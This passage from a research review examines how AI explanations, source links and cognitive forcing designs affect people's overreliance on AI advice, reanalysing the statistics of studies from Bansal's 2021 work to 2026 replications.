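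Evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override the AI when it recommended failure on objective grounds, especially if they had a rationale to read. Lane and colleagues interpret this as a sign of scrutiny, but evaluators who already disagreed with the AI could equally have been clicking to find support for their view.

### Judging whether a tutor's praise is effective

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. (This is not the team that tested similar cases with and without feature weights.) Participants read a tutor's message to a student and decided whether it was effective praise, which credits the student's effort instead of offering a generic "good job". Each person judged 20 messages without AI and 20 in each of four AI conditions: GPT-4's verdict alone, with highlighted words, with a written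 reason, and with both. GPT-4 was wrong on 4 of the 20 messages in each AI condition.

| | Tutors: wrong verdicts accepted | Lay people: wrong verdicts accepted | Tutors: right verdicts rejected | Lay people: right verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI shown | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Highlights | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Written reason | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
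| Both | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

The first row shows that people reached more than half of the AI's wrong verdicts on their own, so the raw overreliance figures greatly overstate how often the AI misled them.

Written reasons significantly raised tutors' acceptance of wrong verdicts and significantly reduced their rejection of right ones (p = .004 for both), while highlights did neither. Accuracy did not change significantly. These results repeat the 2021 pattern. They can't be explained by tutors skipping the explanations, since tutors spent about ten seconds on each message with a written reason and six with the verdict alone.

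The evidence is stronger than in many of these studies because everyone tried every condition and the messages varied from person to person. However, GPT-4's published accuracy implies only about 25 wrong verdicts in the whole set of messages.

### Whether expertise protects people from explanations

Expertise could help in two ways that the research often treats as one. Experts may accept wrong advice less often in general, or explanations may increase their acceptance of wrong advice less than they increase other people's. Only the second would mean that expertise protects against a persuasive but wrong explanation.

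Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts followed incorrect AI advice less often than non-experts did. Four of the 11 studies that looked at clinicians' decisions found that experts agreed with the AI less often, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Nagendran and colleagues cite a radiology experiment in which specialists rejected poor advice considerably more often than other physicians did, though they still accepted some of it. They also cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI's wrong answer about a skin condition. Medical training in general evidently isn't enough to make physicians reject wrong advice, and the relevant kind of training may be quite narrow.

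The tutoring data also cast doubt on whether the general advantage reflects better judgment of advice. Tutors were more reluctant than lay people to accept advice, so they accepted fewer wrong verdicts but also rejected more right ones. They were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Discrimination (d′) with the verdict alone, calculated from the table's underlying figures, was 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for lay people. Tutors were also no more accurate than lay people without AI (70% against 71%), and their average age was 22, so their training may not have given them much expertise at this task.

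The two experiments with written rationales found no sign that explanations mislead experts less. In the tutoring study, written reasons raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by about 8 points among tutors and 4 among lay people, averaged over the conditions with and without highlights. Chen and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise protected people. Lane and colleagues found that rationales affected the 72 experts among their evaluators in the same way as the 156 community screeners. They counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, including employees and financial sponsors, so some of the 72 may have known little about health projects.

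The skin-condition study suggests protection, but only weakly, because the physicians' unaided accuracy was low. In an X-ray experiment that Gaube and colleagues published in 2023, explanations improved the accuracy of physicians who did not specialise in reading X-rays, but not of those who did, according to Nagendran and colleagues. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the non-specialists rejected more bad advice or accepted more good advice.

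A cleaner test would give specialists a task at which they are clearly better than other people but still make mistakes, and show them wrong recommendations with and without explanations. It could also vary the AI's confidence, because one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that when confidence was low, explanations helped experts but not non-experts.

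## Explanations written by language models

Language models wrote the rationales that swayed tutors and proposal screeners. They also write most of the explanations that people now see in daily life, because chatbots rarely answer a factual question without adding supporting details. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest that this comes from training, since developers tune chatbots to people's preferences and people prefer longer answers.

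Highlighted words and feature weights are meant to describe what the AI did with its input. A written explanation gives reasons to believe the answer, but the model may have reached that answer in some other way. For example, Kim and colleagues got explanations of wrong answers for their study by giving ChatGPT the wrong answer and asking why it was correct. These explanations were much like the ones ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question.

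*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's computation) from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to a reader) and its utility (whether it helps the reader decide well). A plausible explanation helps someone decide whether to accept a single answer only if wrong answers tend to come with less plausible explanations.

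Language models can be persuasive on either side of a question. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told several leading models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. These were conversations rather than explained recommendations, and the instructions allowed the models to lie. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), changing the prompt was enough to shift the tone of explanations from neutral to extremely persuasive, as measured by text analysis.

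### An early result from fact-checking

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of them correctly. The five groups had only 16 people each, and each person judged 20 claims. The table shows how often participants were right and their discrimination (d′), calculated from those figures.

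| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation agreed with it 65% of the time. People who saw only the claim happened to give the same wrong answer 51% of the time. Many who read the explanation wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

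The experiment shows that people follow convincing wrong explanations. But no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone might have misled people just as often.

### The closest test of the 2021 claim

Kim and colleagues included the missing baseline in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions from a set of 12, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once and never learned whether Theta's answers were right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the summer of 2024.

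In the table below, c is the response bias from signal detection theory, and a more negative c means that people accepted answers more readily. Both d′ and c are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
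| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

People who saw only Theta's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right.

Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as the original claim predicts. Without links, acceptance of right answers rose by 11 points (0.60 on the log-odds scale, p = .002) and acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points. With links, the increases were 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 points for wrong answers.

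Kim and colleagues report no separate test of the increase for wrong answers. A rough calculation from their percentages, which treats every decision as independent, suggests that the 4.6-point rise alone could be due to chance. But the average of the rises with and without links is 6.7 points, almost three times its standard error, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

The last two columns separate willingness to accept advice (c) from the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′). Explanations shifted c by about a quarter of a standard deviation both with and without links. They had no consistent effect on d′, which rose by 0.17 without links and fell by 0.05 with them. This is consistent with the interpretation of the 2021 result that explanations make people more willing to accept advice but no worse at judging it.

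Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, and 28% did if they saw one. Their average confidence in their final answer was 4.9 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 5.5 with one.

The experiment used only 12 questions, so it provides little evidence about how much the effect varies between questions. But Kim and colleagues randomly assigned questions to conditions, so an unusual question could not consistently favour one condition.

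The baseline is a bigger concern, because people are used to chatbots that explain themselves and may have found a bare one-sentence answer suspicious. In the exit questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Some of the difference may therefore come from distrust of bare answers rather than from explanations being persuasive.

### Why one significant result is not enough

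The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a newer model, GPT-5.1. The 240 participants all had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the advice participants received was right for 12 of the listings. Half the participants also saw written explanations.

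| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in log-odds (standard error) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% | 0.233 (0.087) | .007 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60.0% | 62.3% | 0.092 (0.141) | .515 |

Only the effect on right advice is significant, but that does not show that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. They made 2,880 decisions about right advice and only 960 about wrong advice, so the effect on wrong advice is much less certain.

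Suppose the measured effect on wrong advice had also been 0.233. Dividing it by its standard error of 0.141 gives 1.65, or a p-value of about .10. The experiment would have found a "significant" effect on right advice and a "non-significant" effect on wrong advice even though the two measured effects were identical.

The measured difference between the two effects was 0.143, with a standard error of 0.165 (p = .387; the paper also gives .404 for what appears to be the same test). The 95% interval, from about −0.18 to 0.47, means that explanations may have improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, left it unchanged or slightly worsened it. The experiment confirms that explanations raise acceptance of right advice but does not establish whether they raise overreliance.

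### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The strongest contrary result comes from Cohen and colleagues, who reused the law-school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study. Besides testing the expert-written explanations discussed earlier, they gave another group of 20 people explanations written by ChatGPT-5. When the AI was wrong, this group answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. When the AI was right, they agreed with it 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%.

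Designers hope explanations will do this, and the gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence that people became better at catching mistakes is weaker. It comes from four questions, and the paper reports identical test statistics for error recovery and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

The explanations may have helped because readers could check each step of a logical argument against the passage on the screen. The wrong explanations may also have been easier to see through because ChatGPT-5 generated them for its own mistakes, whereas in 2021 a researcher wrote them to sound convincing.

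Explanations did not help in the same team's experiments with visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. People who saw written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right answer in 16.2% of cases where the AI was wrong. This was the lowest rate among four kinds of AI help, though the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

In a separate experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation barely changed their accuracy (48.8%) but raised their confidence. A verbal argument about shapes may be hard to check because the reader has to translate it back into the picture.

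The newest models in these experiments, ChatGPT-5 and GPT-5.1, date from 2025. Models released in 2026 make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer opportunities for overreliance. But they may give better arguments for their remaining mistakes, and experiments with older models can't show how people would respond to those arguments.

### Links and documents

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources helped participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but explanations did not. When Theta gave no explanation, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6 (interaction −0.83 in log-odds, p = .002). When Theta also gave an explanation, links still lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points.

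This may be because people used the links to check the answer. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while working with ChatGPT, and in 7 of the 11 cases where they overcame a wrong answer, they had looked at sources. In the main experiment, however, people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.

| When Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
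|---|---|
| No links available | 19.5% |
| Links available but not opened | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 37.0% |

About half of the overall improvement came from decisions where people opened no links, so checking the sources can't easily explain all of it. Links making answers seem more authoritative can't easily explain it either, because that should have led people to accept more wrong answers. The people who opened links may also have been more careful to begin with, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Showing some people links that don't work would help separate the effect of reading a source from the effect of seeing one listed.

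Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made evidence much easier to reach by putting two documents behind buttons on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites and could use the AI's verdict or choose to "do more research". The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, and half of them were wrong. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim.

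One group saw only the AI's verdict and certainty score. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the score, showing where the documents agreed or conflicted.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
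| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Warren and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts (p = .164), and they found no sign that the effect depended on whether the verdict was right. They conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can read the evidence.

The results are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. All three groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show that the documents prevented harm. Each group also made only about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts, too few to rule out an increase as large as the 4.6 points Kim and colleagues found. The explanation of the verdict raised use of wrong verdicts by 4 points.

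The low overall use of wrong verdicts is not good evidence for the documents either. Choosing to do more research is easier than contradicting the AI, and outside the experiment the research would take time.

The last column of the table shows perhaps the most informative result. People who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, presumably because they treated the explanation as a summary. Whether this is a problem depends on how accurate the summary is. Some participants said they had spotted errors by opening the documents and comparing them with the explanation.

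Si and colleagues found little benefit from adding explanations to evidence. People who saw both Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation told true claims from false ones about as well as people who saw only the passages (d′ of 0.95 and 0.91), and took slightly longer (2.7 minutes per claim compared with 2.5). People who saw only the explanation took one minute per claim, so its main advantage was speed.

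### Contradictions that readers can see

Sometimes an explanation contains evidence that the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Readers could spot this contradiction without outside knowledge.

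Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not (p = .002). They accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the effect of the explanation.

Kim and colleagues noticed the contradictions after collecting the explanations and did not assign them at random. They compared three questions with nine others, and the wrong answers to those three may have been less tempting even without the contradictions. However, Si and colleagues provide some support for an effect of contradictions. When their participants rejected a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, they most often (in 41% of cases) said they had noticed that the explanation contradicted it.

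Explanations that contradict themselves are the clearest example of explanations readers can check. Like the highlighted line that ran through a wall in the maze studies, a contradiction exposes a mistake to someone who doesn't know the answer. But most people accepted the contradictory answers. Designers also can't rely on a model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong, and a more capable model may do so less often.

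The used-car experiment tested another kind of visible conflict. Half the participants saw GPT-5.1's overall advice along with two assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. Showing the assessments made no difference to people's decisions when the two disagreed. When they agreed, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%.

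Ignoring the disagreement was reasonable. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, and people cannot tell from a disagreement which assessment is wrong. Agreement was equally uninformative, but people treated it as confirmation.

### Arguments against the answer

A designer can also show arguments on both sides. Si and colleagues showed one group an explanation of why each claim was true and another of why it was false, without a verdict. When ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong, this group was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw the verdict and a single explanation. When the verdict was right, the group that saw both sides was less accurate, at 73% compared with 87%.

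Discrimination was almost the same in the two groups (0.76 and 0.74), so opposing arguments seem to have made people more sceptical without making them better at judging when ChatGPT was right. Because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, that scepticism lowered overall accuracy, which by the formula given earlier was about 69% with opposing arguments and 76% with a single explanation. Some of the change may also come from removing the verdict rather than adding the counterargument.

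People most often decided by judging which side sounded stronger, rather than by checking either one. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's argument for the claim only repeated that he was third, while its argument against gave his correct rank, fifth. Someone who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from these arguments which rank is right.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, reasoned that the best kind of argument depends on how much a person already trusts the AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered, saw the AI's advice and its confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In the adaptive conditions, the AI argued for its answer when trust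 was below 5 and gave reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

Most of the experiments used a simulated AI with explanations written by GPT-4o. The last one used a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with 30 people in each of two groups. When trust was high, people switched to the AI's wrong answers 42.4% of the time with the adaptive explanations and 56.4% of the time without them. When trust was low, they rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time with the adaptive explanations and 65.1% of the time without them.

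In the earlier experiments, supporting explanations helped when people saw them only at moments of low trust. Showing them all the time brought no similar gains and made the doctors less accurate. This suggests that an explanation can correct too much scepticism with less harm from overreliance if people see it only when they are sceptical.

The comparison at moments of high or low trust is not fully randomised. Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned people to conditions, but each condition then influenced when and for whom trust became high or low. The method also requires a measure of how much someone trusts the AI. When the researchers tried to infer trust from people's past interactions, estimates from the best of their five methods correlated only 0.51 with the trust ratings people gave.

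It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the content of the arguments, because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In another of the experiments, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high.

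## The 2021 cognitive forcing experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had already tested whether a pause like Srinivasan and Thomason's, or a similar obstacle, could make people use explanations better. They kept the explanations the same and changed how people accessed the AI's advice. They called these changes cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine.

### Origins in medical diagnosis

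An emergency doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may stop looking for others. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry proposed teaching doctors to interrupt their reasoning at points where such mistakes are common. One example is the diagnostic time-out, in which a doctor whose patient does not improve on asthma treatment stops to ask whether the patient has asthma, instead of which drug to add.

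*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a range of such measures. One of the strictest is removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. Checklists and rules such as "consider the opposite" leave more to the doctor's judgment. Some emergency physicians avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have examined the patient, which is much like answering before seeing an AI's recommendation.

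The idea rests on a theory that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. System 1 handles most everyday decisions well, but it makes predictable mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues argue that judging every explanation on its merits takes System 2 effort, which people avoid. People instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow it accordingly. If so, a better explanation won't help someone who doesn't think about it, but an interface that prompts thinking might. (The cost-benefit account from the maze studies differs in treating unchecked acceptance as a choice.)

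The medical evidence was mixed, and still is. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, and that nobody has established how many errors biases cause. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interventions at the moment of decision work better than teaching. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022), a meta-analysis of 26 studies, estimated that such tools can slightly improve accuracy.

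*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors and medical students completed a short checklist after each of ten cases, with questions including whether they were sure and what the worst case would be. The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct cases and the control group 3.1, a difference that was not significant. Only 76 of 300 recruits gave usable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Doctors who tried the checklist in separate interviews liked it.

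### The meal task

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and kept 199. Participants saw photographs of meals, each with one ingredient much higher in carbohydrate than the others. They chose an ingredient to remove and another to replace it, each from a separate list of about ten. The best replacement was low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour.

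A simulated AI helped with both choices and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next-highest carbohydrate content. For a hypothetical plate of rice, broccoli and chicken, it would miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four top-ranked replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. Flavour similarity was the number of flavour molecules that two ingredients share, divided by the number found in either. The AI ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of the two scores, which favours those with similar scores on both measures. For example, a replacement that scores 90% on carbohydrate reduction and 10% on flavour similarity gets 18%, while one that scores 50% on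 both gets 50%.

One condition had no AI. Two were ordinary designs that showed the recommendation and explanation immediately:

- **Explanation:** the recommendation and explanation as described.
- **Uncertainty:** the same, plus the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure.

The other three used cognitive forcing, with the same explanation:

- **On demand:** people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
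- **Update:** people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

Each participant used two conditions, with 12 scored questions in each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

Someone could notice that the rice was missing by comparing the photograph with the AI's list, without knowing anything about carbohydrates. The explanation therefore gave people a way to spot the AI's mistakes, as the highlighted line did in the maze studies, though a missing item is easier to overlook than a line through a wall.

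### Wrong recommendations

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The table shows results for the questions the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ingredient to remove** | | | |
| Right answer | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
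| Another wrong answer | – | 27% | 26% |
| **Ingredient and replacement together** | | | |
| Right answer | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |
| Another wrong answer | – | 68% | 65% |

Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, a statistically significant drop of about a third of a standard deviation (p = .003, d = 0.36). The share of right answers rose from 8% to 27%, which was also significant and a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.66). With an ordinary design, wrong advice lowered the share of right answers by 41 percentage points compared with having no AI, and cognitive forcing recovered just under half of that loss.

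On the full decision, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. This measure probably misses a lot of overreliance. The AI offered four replacements, so a person could accept its wrong ingredient and then pick its second suggestion, which would presumably count as a different wrong answer rather than as overreliance. The AI's mistake was always in the ingredient, so the choice of ingredient is the more informative measure. But Buçinca and colleagues did not name either measure as the main outcome in advance, and the full decision alone gives much weaker support for forcing.

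Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. Across all questions, they got both choices right 33% of the time with forcing and 35% with the ordinary designs, compared with 17% without AI. They got the ingredient right 57%, 56% and 42% of the time, respectively.

This is probably because forcing also made people reject some good advice. The paper doesn't report results for correct recommendations separately, but the accuracy formula lets us estimate them. With the ordinary designs, 56% = 0.75 × R + 0.25 × 8%, so people accepted about 72% of correct recommendations on the ingredient. With forcing, they accepted about 67%.

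Forcing therefore seems to have cut acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and of right advice by only 5. d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, which suggests that people became better at this as well as more reluctant to accept advice. Both d′ values come from rounded averages with standard errors of two or three points, so the improvement is plausible but not established.

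By the same estimates, forcing would improve people's choice of ingredient only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by almost four percentage points.

### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

After each block, participants rated the system on five-point scales. People who trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it did better when the AI was wrong, and so did people who found the task harder. Buçinca and colleagues conclude there is a trade-off, because people give the worst ratings to the designs that reduce overreliance the most.

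The average ratings support this only in part:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use it often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust its suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The cognitive forcing designs made the system seem more complex than the ordinary designs did, but they did not make the task seem harder. Differences in trust and preference between the two kinds of design were not significant, and people clearly preferred forcing to having no AI. Some of the link between low ratings and good performance may come from differences between people rather than designs, since people who distrust an AI will tend to rate it lower and overrule it more often.

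People may not put up with forcing outside an experiment. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may accept the extra steps, but consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only on the small share of decisions where it is likely to help, which would require predicting which decisions those are.

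### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing might widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't. Psychologists call this enjoyment need for cognition, regard it as a stable personality trait and measure it with a questionnaire. Buçinca's team used four of the questionnaire's items, split participants at the median score and analysed each half.

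| When the AI was wrong | High: ordinary | High: forcing | Low: ordinary | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Overreliance fell significantly among people with a high need for cognition (p = .004) but not among those with a low need for cognition. Both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, but only the high group improved significantly on the full decision. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition.

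The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. *To Trust or to Think* reports a separate test for each group but no test of whether the effects differed. Overreliance fell by 20 points in one group and 13 in the other, and the standard error of that seven-point gap is about 11 points, based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics. The gap on the full decision is larger relative to its uncertainty, but only about 1.4 standard errors.

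The table also shows a result that is puzzling under the two-process theory. With the ordinary designs, people who enjoy thinking accepted more wrong advice than people who don't (77% against 50%). Both groups found almost no right answers, so the people who enjoy thinking did not make up for it that way. By the same calculation as before, they accepted about 85% of right recommendations and the other group about 57%, so they were more inclined to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

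Carelessness may explain some of this. People in the low group chose an ingredient that was neither right nor the AI's suggestion 38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group. Online workers who click almost at random will rarely agree with the AI, so they look resistant to bad advice.

People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while people with a low need for cognition rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second group might therefore benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

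### The missing groups

The experiment cannot test whether explanations increase overreliance, because no condition showed participants the AI's recommendation alone. The high rate of overreliance shows only that these explanations did not prevent it.

The experiment also cannot show that forcing works by making people think about explanations, as the theory proposes. The update and wait designs gave people time to solve the problem themselves, which would have helped even if they had ignored the explanation. In the on-demand design, people could avoid being misled by never clicking the button. Separating these possibilities requires four groups: forcing with explanations, forcing without explanations, explanations without forcing, and neither. If forcing works through the explanations, it should help much less when there are none. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a later paper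 discussed above, included a group without explanations.

In a 2022 blog post, computer scientist Jessica Hullman suggests that the effect of making people stop and think is most useful as a baseline, because it estimates how much of an improvement comes from attention alone. Researchers could then see whether a more elaborate design, such as a new kind of explanation, improves results further.

### Pooled and unreported designs

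The headline results compare the three forcing designs combined with the two ordinary designs combined. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the forcing designs, but the experiment was too small to show that all three worked equally well. Participants made 663 decisions with wrong AI advice across the five designs, or roughly 130 per design. With that many decisions, two forcing designs would have had to differ by about 14 points in overreliance for the difference to be significant, and that is nearly the size of the whole effect. The results therefore don't show whether designers should add a button, add a delay or ask people to answer first.

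The experiment also included three exploratory designs that the paper mentions but does not describe or report results for. Twelve of the excluded participants had seen only those designs. If any of the three were forcing designs that failed, the published average would be too favourable, though there is no particular reason to think any were.

Another 49 people were excluded because in more than 55% of questions they chose an ingredient that was not on the plate. This rule may have affected some designs more than others, because careless people who copied the AI would always choose something on the plate and stay in the data, while careless people with no advice on the screen would often guess and be dropped. That would make the ordinary designs look somewhat worse than forcing.

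Finally, the AI was wrong on only six questions, apparently the same six for every participant, so one or two unusual meals could have swayed the result. One or two unusual reviews could likewise have swayed the result of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

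## Later tests of cognitive forcing

The 2021 experiment averaged the results of three kinds of forcing and never showed the AI's recommendation without an explanation. Later researchers have tested the kinds one at a time, on tasks ranging from matching faces to reviewing an AI's writing plan. None of the tests below used the meal task, so all are conceptual replications. Several found no benefit, and in two of them, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted more wrong advice than people who saw it immediately.

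### Answering first

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, ran the four-group comparison that the 2021 study lacked. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI predicted each student's outcome and was wrong about four. About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others answered first, then saw it and could change their answers. Within each half, some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw the three facts about the student that best supported it.

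Answering first increased overreliance by 0.46 on the log-odds scale (p = .001). The paper's overall accuracy and agreement rates imply that participants accepted about 82% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones. Near 50%, an effect of 0.46 is a rise of about 11 percentage points, for example from 45% to 56%. Agreement with the AI across all 15 students rose by only about three points (p = .06), and the four wrong predictions account for nearly all of that rise. Acceptance of right predictions therefore seems to have barely changed, which would mean that people who answered first were slightly worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

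Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, whether or not people answered first. This counts against the theory behind forcing, which predicts that explanations should become more useful once people have to think. It also counts against a large effect like the one Bansal and colleagues reported, because the experiment had a recommendation-only baseline and its explanations always supported the AI's answer. But if the study measured the effect of explanations only as precisely as the effect of answering first, it could easily have missed a five-point rise in overreliance.

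Spillner and colleagues were surprised by the increase, partly because their set-up should have favoured forcing. Participants earned £3 however well they did. Someone who didn't care about the task would tend to accept the AI's prediction if it appeared immediately, but keep their own answer if they had already given one, so answering first would appear to reduce overreliance. The researchers suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion, but they did not test this. All the evidence on wrong predictions also comes from the same four students.

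Whether people answered before seeing the AI's advice also changed how explanations affected trust. Trust in the AI was slightly higher with explanations than without them when people answered first (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), but slightly lower when they did not (3.09 against 3.25). Findings about trust from experiments that make everyone answer first may therefore not apply to systems that show advice immediately.

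Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found the same increase in overreliance. They showed 86 people 120 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same man. The AI was a real face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs and gave no explanations. People judged a third of the pairs alone and a third with the AI's answer beside the photographs. For the remaining third, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

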